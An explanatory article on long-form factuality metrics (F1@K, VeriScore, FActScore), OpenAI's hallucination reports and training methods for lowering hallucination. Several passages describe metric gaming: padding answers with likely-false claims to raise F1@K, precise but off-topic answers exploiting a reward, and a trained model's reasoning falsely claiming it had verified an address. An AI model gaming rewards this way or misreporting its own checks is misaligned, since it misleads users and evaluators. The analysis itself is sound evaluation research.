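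The least realistic assumption is that facts are random. Many real facts follow from others, so a model can store one and work out the rest. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model with 160 bits of memory is given 250 facts, each of which determines the answers to ten questions. Its minimum error over all 5,000 questions is 72%. If each fact determined the answer to only one question, the same formula would give 88%.

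The rules that connect facts take up memory as well. Xu and colleagues trained small models on artificial facts and rules, such as "the mother of someone's father is their grandmother". When they added rules without adding facts, models of a given size accepted more false claims, though larger models did better. Rules also help little with the details that fill out a long biography, such as the year of a minor award, because a model has to remember those or look them up.

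## What does a single combined score reward?

When a model writes 40 claims instead of 10, readers usually get more correct information but also a higher hallucination rate. To rank models, evaluators must decide whether the extra information justifies the higher rate. Many do this with a formula that combines factual precision and detail into one number. *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known formula, F1@K.

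### How F1@K works

The evaluator first chooses K, the number of supported claims that a sufficiently detailed answer should contain. For an answer with T claims, of which S are supported,

precision = S/T and recall = min(S/K, 1).

Recall rises with each supported claim until there are K of them, and then stays at 1. Unlike recall against a list of reference facts, it gives credit for any supported claim. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

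F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. For example, an answer with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. If no claim is supported, the score is zero.

When S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

When S is larger than K, it becomes 2S/(T + S), which depends only on precision.

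*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses a short biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, containing 14 claims, as a worked example. The paper reports a precision of 0.43 and, with K set to 7, a score of 0.57. These figures are consistent with six supported claims, since 6/14 ≈ 0.43 and 2 × 6 ÷ (14 + 7) ≈ 0.57.

The simplified formula equals precision multiplied by 2T/(T + K). The score therefore equals precision for an answer with K claims, and is higher than precision for a longer answer and lower for a shorter one. The Flaherty biography has 2K claims, so its score is a third higher than its precision.

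### When does another claim raise the score?

Suppose a model could add one more claim, which has probability *p* of being supported. If the answer has fewer than K supported claims, its expected score changes from 2S/(T + K) to 2(S + *p*)/(T + K + 1). This is an increase whenever

*p* > S/(T + K),

and the right-hand side is half the current score. An answer that scores 0.75 therefore gains, on average, from any claim with more than a 37.5% chance of being supported, even though such a claim may well be false. Because no score can exceed 1, the break-even probability below K is never higher than 50%.

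Once an answer has K supported claims, adding more doesn't raise recall. A new claim then raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision. The table shows how the score changes with length for an answer that is 90% accurate at every length, with K set to 40.

| Claims | Supported claims | F1@40 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
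| 10 | 9 | 0.36 | 18% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 30 | 27 | 0.77 | 39% |
| 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 45% |
| 50 | 45 | 0.95 | 90% |

The score rewards guessing until the answer reaches K supported claims, then abruptly switches to rewarding caution. The formula doesn't account for the subject of the question or the harm an error could do.

The break-even probability is also lowest for the weakest answers. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model had an average F1@20 of 0.37 on biographies. Adding a claim to an answer with that score is worthwhile if the claim has more than an 18.5% chance of being supported. On average, 35% of the model's claims were supported, so it could raise its score by adding claims about half as reliable as its usual ones.

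The same arithmetic determines how many unsupported claims a supported claim can offset. At a score of 0.5, one extra supported claim offsets three unsupported ones. At 0.75, three offset five, and near a perfect score the ratio is one to one. An evaluator who thinks a false claim does more harm than a true one does good would want it to take more than one supported claim to offset an unsupported one, and might prefer a rule that sets an explicit penalty for each error.

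These results follow from the definition and do not show that models behave this way. To exploit the formula, a model would need to estimate fairly well how likely each claim is to pass the checker, which may reject true but obscure claims. Training could still push a model toward this behavior. FactAlign, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues reproduced, treats an answer as desirable if its F1@100 exceeds the model's own average. With K at 100, an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.53, and adding a claim with a 27% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. FactAlign also trains on labels for individual sentences, which may discourage some of these guesses.

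### How much does K matter?

The next table applies F1@K to the three answers about the Panama Canal. Answer A had 5 supported claims out of 5, B had 34 out of 40, and C had 57 out of 60 but was mostly off topic.

| K | A | B | C | Break-even probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 85% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 85% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 85% |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 43% |
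| 64 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 33% |

A falls from first place to last when K rises from 5 to 6. K also determines whether B's author should add a claim that has a 50% chance of being true. Adding it would lower the expected score if K is 20 and raise it if K is 40.

Differences in accuracy look small among high scores. With K at 20, B scores 0.92 and C scores 0.97, although B's hallucination rate is three times as high. When S is above K, the score falls short of 1 by (T − S)/(T + S), which is only a little more than half the hallucination rate when errors are few.

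C beats B at every K because it has higher precision and more supported claims. But Wei and colleagues designed F1@K to work with SAFE, which discards irrelevant claims. If a perfect filter left C with ten claims, all supported, C's F1@40 would drop to 0.40, well below B's 0.85. VeriScore uses the same formula without a relevance filter, so it would rank C first. Whether F1@K penalizes a digression therefore depends on which claims the evaluator counts.

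K also sets the length of the best-scoring answer. In the earlier example, a model writes claims in batches of ten, each less reliable than the last. With K at 20, the score peaks at about 0.94 after two batches and drops to 0.89 after four. With K at 40, the fourth batch raises the score from 0.75 to 0.80, and a fifth would raise it further if its claims had more than about a 40% chance of being true.

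### Why rankings settle down when K is large

*Long-form factuality in large language models* reports results for thirteen models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and PaLM-2 families. Larger models generally did better. These models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest, but Wei and colleagues' finding that it was "relatively stable at sufficiently large K values" still matters.

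Some of this stability comes from the formula, so it doesn't by itself show that the choice of K is unimportant. For example, one answer might have 30 claims, all supported, while another has 60, of which 40 are supported.

| K | 30 of 30 supported | 40 of 60 supported |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The second answer has 20 unsupported claims, yet it scores higher at every K above 60. As K grows, T has less effect on 2S/(T + K), and the ranking approaches a ranking by detail level alone. The ranking is stable at large K because precision hardly affects it, so this stability does not show that the more detailed models are also more accurate.

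*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that show this effect in two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, tested on LongFact with K set to 64. The original had a precision of 68.5% and an F1@64 of 0.637. A version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a higher precision, 76.0%, but an F1@64 of only 0.507 because its recall was much lower.

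Recall of 0.614 and 0.403 implies that the original averaged at least 39 supported claims per answer and the other version at least 26. If K were 20, most answers from both would probably have full recall, and the more precise model would probably rank first.

### Where does K come from?

Wei and colleagues define K as the number of supported facts that "we desire", and in their abstract they describe it as a user's preferred response length. This gives K a clear meaning, but the preferred length varies by user and by question. Someone who asks when the Panama Canal opened wants fewer facts than someone who asks for its history.

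VeriScore takes K from the models instead of from users. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers to a given type of question. The results were:

| Type of question | K |
|---|---|
| LongFact | 32 |
| Biographies | 26 |
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 24 |
| History questions from Reddit | 21 |
| Requests for simple explanations from Reddit | 21 |
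| Conversations that users shared from ChatGPT | 11 |

This method adapts K to the kind of question, but all questions of the same kind get the same K. It also measures how much models write rather than how much readers need.

The median counts unsupported claims too, so full recall is harder to reach than it may appear. An answer of exactly median length has full recall only if every claim is supported. Otherwise, its score equals its precision.

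Marinescu and colleagues' results show how little F1@K can add to precision. They used one model to write all the answers in four of their five datasets and set K to the median number of claims in each dataset. On history questions from Reddit, precision and F1@K differed by no more than about 0.02, whichever checking method they used. This did not harm their comparison of checkers, but F1@K provided almost no information about detail.

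When K comes from a group of models, an answer's score also depends on which other models are in the group. If an evaluator adds several wordy models, K rises and shorter answers lose points even though they haven't changed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs, and that a model that gives short, direct answers loses points if the others add background information, even when the question doesn't call for it.

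The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 out of 100 across six kinds of question, compared with 56.0 for the June version. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter answers, which averaged about nine sentences instead of 16. A user who prefers short answers might not consider the newer version worse.

Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models, which changes K, could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. For example, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 28 scores 0.50 with K at 20 and 0.40 with K at 32. The differences between models can be much smaller than this. With irrelevant claims removed, the untrained model and the four trained versions that wrote long biographies all scored between 0.29 and 0.34. Amatya and colleagues therefore fixed K at 20 for biographies and 19 for general factual questions.

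A suitable K also depends on how finely the evaluator divides an answer into claims. SAFE extracts about twice as many claims as VeriScore, so a K of 32 with VeriScore requires roughly as much detail as a K of 67 with SAFE. Changing the extractor but keeping the same K therefore changes the required level of detail.

F1@K scores from separate studies are difficult to compare when the studies use different values of K. For LongFact, Song and colleagues used a K of 32, while Li and colleagues used 64. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 would score 0.83 with a K of 32 and 0.58 with a K of 64, even if both studies counted claims the same way.

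### FActScore's penalty for short answers

FActScore, as Min and colleagues defined it, measures only precision, but the software also penalizes short answers. According to a copy of its instructions on ecosyste.ms, the penalty applies when an answer has fewer than a set number of facts, ten by default.

With the default setting, the software would lower A's score but leave B and C at 85% and 95%. It does not reward detail beyond ten claims, so the penalty would not distinguish GPT-4's biographies from ChatGPT's much shorter ones.

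Even with K set to 10, F1@K differs from FActScore's penalty because F1@K counts supported claims, while the penalty counts all claims. Adding a false claim always lowers a positive F1@K, because the total number of claims (T) increases and the number of supported claims (S) does not. Under FActScore's penalty, the same false claim can raise the score of a very short answer if the penalty shrinks by more than precision falls.

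FActScore's length penalty discourages one-sentence answers, but a model can avoid it by writing ten safe claims and stopping. This may suit an evaluator who mainly wants to measure accuracy. Published FActScores are comparable only if the evaluators applied the penalty in the same way.

### Is one number worth having?

The main argument for a combined score is practical. A leaderboard has to rank models in a single order, and a developer choosing between several versions of a model has to pick one. If the evaluator provides only separate numbers, readers will combine them anyway, perhaps without stating how, whereas with F1@K the rule is at least public.

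A combined score also penalizes answers that contain few supported claims, even when their precision is high. In Amatya and colleagues' study, a method called FAITH produced a model that answered biography prompts with about one sentence, averaging 0.4 supported claims. After irrelevant claims were removed, this model had the highest precision of all, 37%, compared with 28% for the untrained model. Its combined score, F1@20, was 0.036, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model.

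For some tasks, the number of claims required (K) is known in advance rather than guessed. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a task in which the model receives a set of claims and has to include all of them in its text. Recall counts only claims from that set, so a true digression cannot raise it.

For open questions, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and argues that the median number of claims is a poor estimate of how many a complete answer would contain. It also objects that recall can exceed 1. Song and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by capping recall at 1, but the cap doesn't make the choice of K any less arbitrary.

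A combined score also hides differences that may matter more than the score. Li and colleagues trained versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model with different rewards, some favouring coverage of a checklist of facts and others favouring truthful claims. The table gives three results on LongFact, with win rates measured against the original model.

| Training reward | Hallucination rate | Recall@64 | F1@64 | Win rate |
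|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 32.8% | 0.729 | 0.695 | 95.0% |
| Checklist accuracy and truthfulness | 23.9% | 0.642 | 0.685 | 49.2% |
| Truthfulness only | 20.7% | 0.633 | 0.685 | 36.8% |

The three models' F1@64 scores are within 0.01 of each other, but the first model's hallucination rate is more than 50% higher than the third's. The judge strongly preferred the first model, perhaps partly because judges tend to favour longer answers. Which of these two models is better depends on the use.

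Evaluators can rank by F1@K and still avoid most of this loss by publishing S and T for every answer. Readers could then calculate the score for any K and see whether the ranking changes.

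## Do newer models hallucinate less by saying less?

A developer can lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to get more facts right or to leave out the claims it is most likely to get wrong. Distinguishing the two requires both the error rate and the amount of correct information per answer. OpenAI published both for GPT-5 in August 2025, and shorter answers alone explain only a small part of GPT-5's lower hallucination rate. OpenAI's later reports mostly omit the amount of correct information, so it is harder to tell whether newer models hallucinate less by saying less.

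### GPT-5 and the models it replaced

OpenAI compared four models on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing turned on. Two of them, o3 and its successor gpt-5-thinking, are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The other two, GPT-4o and its successor gpt-5-main, respond faster.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer (estimate) |
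|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |

The last column is calculated from the others. An answer with S correct claims and a hallucination rate of *h* has about S × *h* ÷ (1 − *h*) false claims. This assumes that each rate was calculated by pooling the claims from all answers. If the rates are instead averages of the rates for individual answers, and longer answers have higher error rates, the true numbers of false claims are higher.

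Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made 6% fewer correct claims per answer and about 70% fewer false ones. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims and about 38% fewer false ones. Both new models said less, but their false claims fell by a much larger percentage than their correct ones.

Newer models make fewer false claims per answer partly because they make fewer claims. On average, o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer and gpt-5-thinking about 7.5. If o3 had made 7.5 claims at its usual error rate, its false claims per answer would have fallen from 1.12 to 0.96, about a fifth of the actual drop to 0.34. By the same calculation, making fewer claims accounts for about two-fifths of the smaller drop from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. But cutting claims at random does not change the hallucination rate, so it explains none of the fall from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking,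 or from 12.9% for GPT-4o to 9.6% for gpt-5-main.

A model that can tell which of its claims are doubtful could lower its hallucination rate more by cutting those claims than by cutting claims at random. An editor who turned an average o3 answer into an average gpt-5-thinking answer only by deleting claims would have to remove 0.78 false claims and 0.5 correct ones. About 61% of the deleted claims would be false, nearly five times o3's usual rate, so o3 would have to be unusually good at identifying its own errors. Turning a GPT-4o answer into a gpt-5-main answer this way would be easier, because only about 30% of the deleted claims would have to be false.

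Stopping earlier would probably not be enough to explain either model's gain. In Zhao and colleagues' GPT-4o biographies, even the later text was about 89% accurate, so only about 11% of the claims cut from the end would have been false. Biographies are a different task, but the gap is large. Leaving out doubtful claims could therefore explain much of gpt-5-main's gain, while gpt-5-thinking probably also got more of its facts right.

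The remaining errors may also have been less serious. The share of answers with a major error fell by 78% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, slightly more than the estimated number of false claims did. Either a smaller share of the errors was major, or the major errors were concentrated in fewer answers.

Grading mistakes could make the improvement look smaller than it was. If the grader wrongly rejected 2% of true claims and made no other mistakes, the true hallucination rates would be about 10.9% for o3 and 2.6% for gpt-5-thinking, a fourfold difference instead of the published threefold one.

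These figures do not show whether the new answers were more helpful. On average, gpt-5-thinking leaves out half a correct claim per answer, which might be padding or might be what the user wanted to know.

### The same comparison without web access

OpenAI also tested the models on prompts from LongFact and FActScore with browsing turned off, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. OpenAI found these hallucination rates:

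| Prompts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| FActScore biographies | 24.2% | 3.7% |

The hallucination rate on biographies fell by 85%, although gpt-5-thinking may not know many more facts than o3. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly and o3 answered 54%, also without web access. The newer model declined about 5% of the questions and got 40% wrong, while o3 answered nearly all and got 46% wrong.

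One explanation is that gpt-5-thinking is better at choosing what to include. A short question is about one particular fact, which the model may not have learned, but in a biography the model can state the facts it has learned well and skip the rest. The SimpleQA results are weak evidence for this because the questions may cover different facts from those a biography needs.

For the long answers in this test, OpenAI reports only claim-level error rates, so readers can't tell whether the newer models leave out correct information, or how much. Suppose an o3 biography has 40 claims, about 30 of them true. A newer model could reach an error rate of 3.7% by keeping all 30 true claims and making only about one false one. It could also reach that rate by making only ten claims, nearly all of them true, but it would then leave out about two-thirds of the correct information in o3's biography.

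### Reasoning models that hallucinate more

Newer models do not always hallucinate less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* compares two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, with the non-reasoning models Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek-V3. The test used six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. VeriScore counted the supported claims, and GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair was better. The table shows averages over the six sets.

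| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

QwQ-32B gave more detailed but less accurate answers than Qwen 2.5. Dividing supported claims by precision on each set of prompts suggests that its answers had roughly 43 unsupported claims on average, compared with 20 for Qwen 2.5. Only about one in five of the added claims was supported. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the same method gives 27 unsupported claims per answer for Llama-3.1-8B, while the paper's own count is 22.

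The trade-off between detail and precision was worst on subjects the models knew little about. On LongFact, QwQ-32B averaged nine more supported claims than Qwen 2.5, but its precision was 56.7%, compared with 73.6% for Qwen 2.5. On biographies, QwQ-32B made about 30 more claims per answer, but averaged only 10.7 supported claims, compared with 10.1 for Qwen 2.5. This fits Zhao and colleagues' idea of facts exhaustion.

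DeepSeek-R1 had a higher hallucination rate than DeepSeek-V3 without giving more correct information. It made about as many claims per answer, but fewer of them were supported.

The judge still preferred both reasoning models. Its preference for QwQ-32B was strongest on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where QwQ-32B won 75.7% of comparisons even though 86% of its claims were unsupported and it had no more supported claims than Qwen 2.5. The judge may have favoured clearer organisation or answers that followed the request more closely, which claim counts do not measure. It may also have mistaken unsupported detail for knowledge.

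These models are now old. OpenAI's results show that reasoning does not have to raise the hallucination rate. In the test with browsing, gpt-5-thinking had less than half the hallucination rate of the faster gpt-5-main and made 22% more correct claims per answer. Even o3 had about the same rate as GPT-4o and made 13% more correct claims.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* suggests that reasoning models hallucinate more because their training mostly rewards correct solutions to maths and coding problems and neglects factual accuracy. OpenAI reports that it trained the GPT-5 models both to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge. OpenAI's account is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because the two comparisons also differ in their models, prompts and web access.

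### GPT-5.5 made more claims

In April 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

The size of that increase can be estimated. The 23% probably means that the share of false claims fell by 23%, because accuracy could rise by 23% only if GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right. If errors are also independent of each other, GPT-5.5 made roughly 20% to 26% more claims per answer. The number of false claims per answer would then be nearly unchanged, while the number of correct claims would have risen by at least a fifth.

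GPT-5.5 is therefore a counterexample to the idea that newer models hallucinate less by saying less. But a reader who saw only the share of answers with an error would conclude that the model had hardly improved.

### What OpenAI's later reports leave out

OpenAI's reports since GPT-5 have used different prompts and different measures.

| Report | Prompts | Share of false claims | Share of answers with an error | Amount of information |
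|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical ChatGPT use | Yes | Major errors only | Correct claims per answer |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | Yes | Yes | More claims than GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Flagged by users | No | Yes | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Three difficult sets | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | No | Yes | Not reported |

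The reports for GPT-5.6 in July and for GPT-6 Astra also measure how often a model repeats the error a user flagged. A model can avoid repeating an error by leaving the subject out. If a user flagged an answer for naming the wrong country as the builder of the Panama Canal, a new answer that named no country would pass.

Prompts flagged by users probably favour newer models as well. They come from conversations in which earlier models failed, so they concentrate on those models' weaknesses. A new model that is equally accurate overall but has different weaknesses would still make fewer errors on them. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use.

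Two OpenAI cards from October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, list only one hallucination test, the one on flagged conversations. Artificial Analysis' results for current Anthropic and Google models do not help here either, because they come from short questions.

### Answer length as a substitute

OpenAI publishes the average length of its models' answers on its health tests. Length in characters is a poor substitute for a count of correct claims, and health questions may not be typical, but the figures show whether the models have become briefer. The table combines results from OpenAI's July report on GPT-5.6 with those for GPT-6 Astra. The scores are raw, before the length adjustment.

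| Model | HealthBench: characters | HealthBench: score | Professional: characters | Professional: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 3,616 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 4,863 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 3,400 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 3,308 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 3,818 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 1,764 | 55.6 | 3,228 | 64.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 3,185 | 68.2 |

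On the original HealthBench, where physicians assigned the points, the newer model, Astra, gives answers 39% shorter than GPT-5's and scores 6.2 points lower. After OpenAI adjusts for length, the scores are nearly equal, at 58.3 for Astra and 57.7 for GPT-5. On HealthBench Professional, Astra's answers are 12% shorter and score 17.2 points higher, so shorter answers do not necessarily cover less. OpenAI considers the original test close to its limit for measuring progress and recommends the Professional version.

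Among GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 wrote the longest health answers and had the most errors, while GPT-5.2 wrote the shortest and had the fewest. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 in their reasoning versions. The shares of answers with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a trade-off between length and accuracy would produce this order.

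Hallucination rates from different reports are not directly comparable. The GPT-5 reasoning model had a hallucination rate of 4.5% in August 2025 and 1.1% in December, but the share of its answers with a major error was 4.8% in August and 7.3% in December. The prompts, the grader or the model must have changed between reports.

OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol made "slightly fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5, judging by the share of answers with any error. Its HealthBench answers were also 24% shorter. If half of GPT-5.5's answers to the flagged conversations contained an error, removing 24% of their claims at random would lower that share to about 41% without making any claim more reliable. So if GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to those conversations were also 24% shorter, a slight improvement on this measure could come entirely from brevity.

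The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol improved much more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) tested it on prompts that call for many facts, on conversations that users had flagged, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Its factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced error rates by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

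*OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that OpenAI tuned this version of Sol to give shorter and more direct answers, and that 68% fewer of them contained an error. Its HealthBench answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If errors are independent, removing 21% of claims at random lowers the share of answers with an error by at most 21% and leaves the error rate per claim unchanged. Shorter answers alone therefore can't account for the 68% drop.

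A new model could lower its error rate just by leaving out claims that would have been wrong. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant makes 100 claims and gets 10 wrong, while the new model makes 79 and gets about 3 wrong, an error rate of 4%. Leaving out 21 of the original 100 claims, including 7 of the wrong ones, would produce the same result.

| | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 90 | 76 | 14 |
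| False claims | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| All claims | 100 | 79 | 21 |

Only a third of the removed claims would have to be false. A model that detects its own errors moderately well might manage that without learning any new facts, but readers would lose about 16% of the correct information. A model that had learned more could produce the same error rates without removing any correct information.

The health results are some evidence that Sol's shorter answers left out little of value. OpenAI reports that Sol's raw score rose from 50.9 to 52.1 on HealthBench and from 21.3 to 27.1 on HealthBench Hard, although its answers were about a fifth shorter on both. On HealthBench Professional, its answers were 4% longer, and the score rose from 40.7 to 56.6.

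Shorter answers are a less likely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's improvement. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, especially at low reasoning settings. The two models' answers were almost the same length on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. If this was also true of the flagged conversations, Astra did not improve by writing less text. It might still have made fewer claims in the same amount of text, for example by replacing specific figures with general statements.

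## What happens when a model is trained to lower its hallucination rate?

Companies rarely explain how they trained a model to hallucinate less. Academic researchers use smaller models, but they usually report precision and detail together and state exactly what the training rewarded. Most of their experiments lowered the hallucination rate, with side effects that depended on the reward. Some models gave fewer correct facts, while others wrote accurate, detailed answers that did not address the question.

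### Early training on pairs of answers

Early experiments used preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) automated the choice of the better answer. A model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and FActScore ranked the biographies.

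Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured the drawbacks of this kind of training. They started with a version of Llama-2 70B trained to imitate human-written answers, then trained it further on pairs of answers chosen for different qualities. The table's claim counts and precision come from biographies. The win rate compares each model with the version trained only to follow instructions, on 805 general instructions.

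| Pairs chosen for | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Following instructions | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Factual precision | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Both | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Both, with a new imitation stage (FLAME) | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training the model to follow instructions added 3.5 supported claims per biography, but also 8.2 unsupported ones. Training it for precision removed both supported and unsupported claims and made it less helpful than the version trained to follow instructions. Training on preference pairs for both goals restored its helpfulness, measured by win rate, but lost about half of the gain in precision. FLAME recovered the lost precision by changing the imitation stage.

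FLAME's training method came from a surprising result in a pilot study with the smaller Llama-2 7B. With a search tool, this model wrote biographies with a precision of 55.4%, compared with 39.1% without one. But when Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the search-based biographies to its own, its precision without search fell to 23.5%. Training it on preference pairs drawn only from its own biographies raised precision to 41.6%. The search-based biographies probably lowered precision because they contained facts the model had not already learned, which trained it to state things whether or not it had learned them. FLAME therefore trains the model to imitate its own answers to factual questions and human answers to everything else.

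Amatya and colleagues later rebuilt FLAME at its full size and confirmed the gain in precision, but not the claim that FLAME achieves it without reducing helpfulness. Their version won only 37.7% of comparisons, compared with the published 51.2%. They had to replace reward models that were never public and a judge model that OpenAI had retired, so the substitutes may explain part of the gap.

### A reward with three parts

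Preference pairs are fixed before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, a program scores each one, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those with high scores. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta, applied this method to long factual answers. With S for supported claims and T for all claims, the reward for an answer is

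S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J.

J is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on J. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The term S/(T + 1) is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. A model could easily exploit a reward based on precision alone, because it can state one certain fact far more reliably than fifty. The researchers therefore considered rewarding the number of supported claims. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim count for less, so the tenth adds about five times as much as the fiftieth.

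These two terms don't measure whether an answer addresses the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by stating that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. This answer was precise and detailed, but almost useless to anyone who wanted to know about Wildes. At the extreme, a model could score well on both terms by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

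The judge is meant to make such answers less rewarding. During training, the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, acts as the judge. It writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the trained model's answer, and picks the better one. With μ at 0.1, winning this comparison adds as much reward to a 40-claim answer as turning about four unsupported claims into supported ones.

Online training also needs a fast checker, because the checker has to score every new answer. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. The Meta researchers reduced this to less than five seconds by running many steps in parallel.

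### The results for Llama-3.1-8B

The researchers had Llama 4, a larger Meta model, write 7,000 questions modelled on real chatbot requests and on LongFact. They used 3,000 of these for fine-tuning. The model wrote ten answers to each question, each with a passage of reasoning, and learned to imitate the answer with the highest precision.

They then trained the fine-tuned model in two ways on the other 4,000 questions. One version learned from preference pairs chosen for the largest gap in precision. The two answers in a pair could differ in length by no more than about 10%. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so without this limit the model could have learned to prefer short answers rather than accurate ones. The other version used online reinforcement learning, with λ at 0 and μ at 0.1. It wrote four answers to each question, and training favoured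 those that scored above the group's average.

The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. GPT-4o decided the win rates, with the original model's answers as the comparison.

| Version | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning and preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
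| Fine-tuning and online training | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning made the model more precise, but its answers contained a quarter less correct information. Training on preference pairs restored the lost detail and raised precision further, yet the judge usually preferred the original model's answers. Online training improved all three measures. It lowered the hallucination rate from 55.0% to 31.9% and the number of unsupported claims per answer from 22.1 to 10.8.

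Only the online version had a judge in its reward, so this is not a clean comparison of preference pairs with online training. A model trained online with the precision term alone had a win rate of 43.5%. By this measure, the judge accounts for about two-thirds of the 16.6-point gap between the two trained versions in the table.

The paper prints two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model's answer includes a founder's name, a figure of 170,000 emergency visits a year, and a claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine was a psychiatrist at the hospital. The trained model's answer leaves out all three but keeps the safer claim that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city. It also adds the street address and some filler, such as a sentence about the hospital adapting to the needs of the city. The trained model's reasoning includes a claim to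 have verified the address before, although the model had no search tool.

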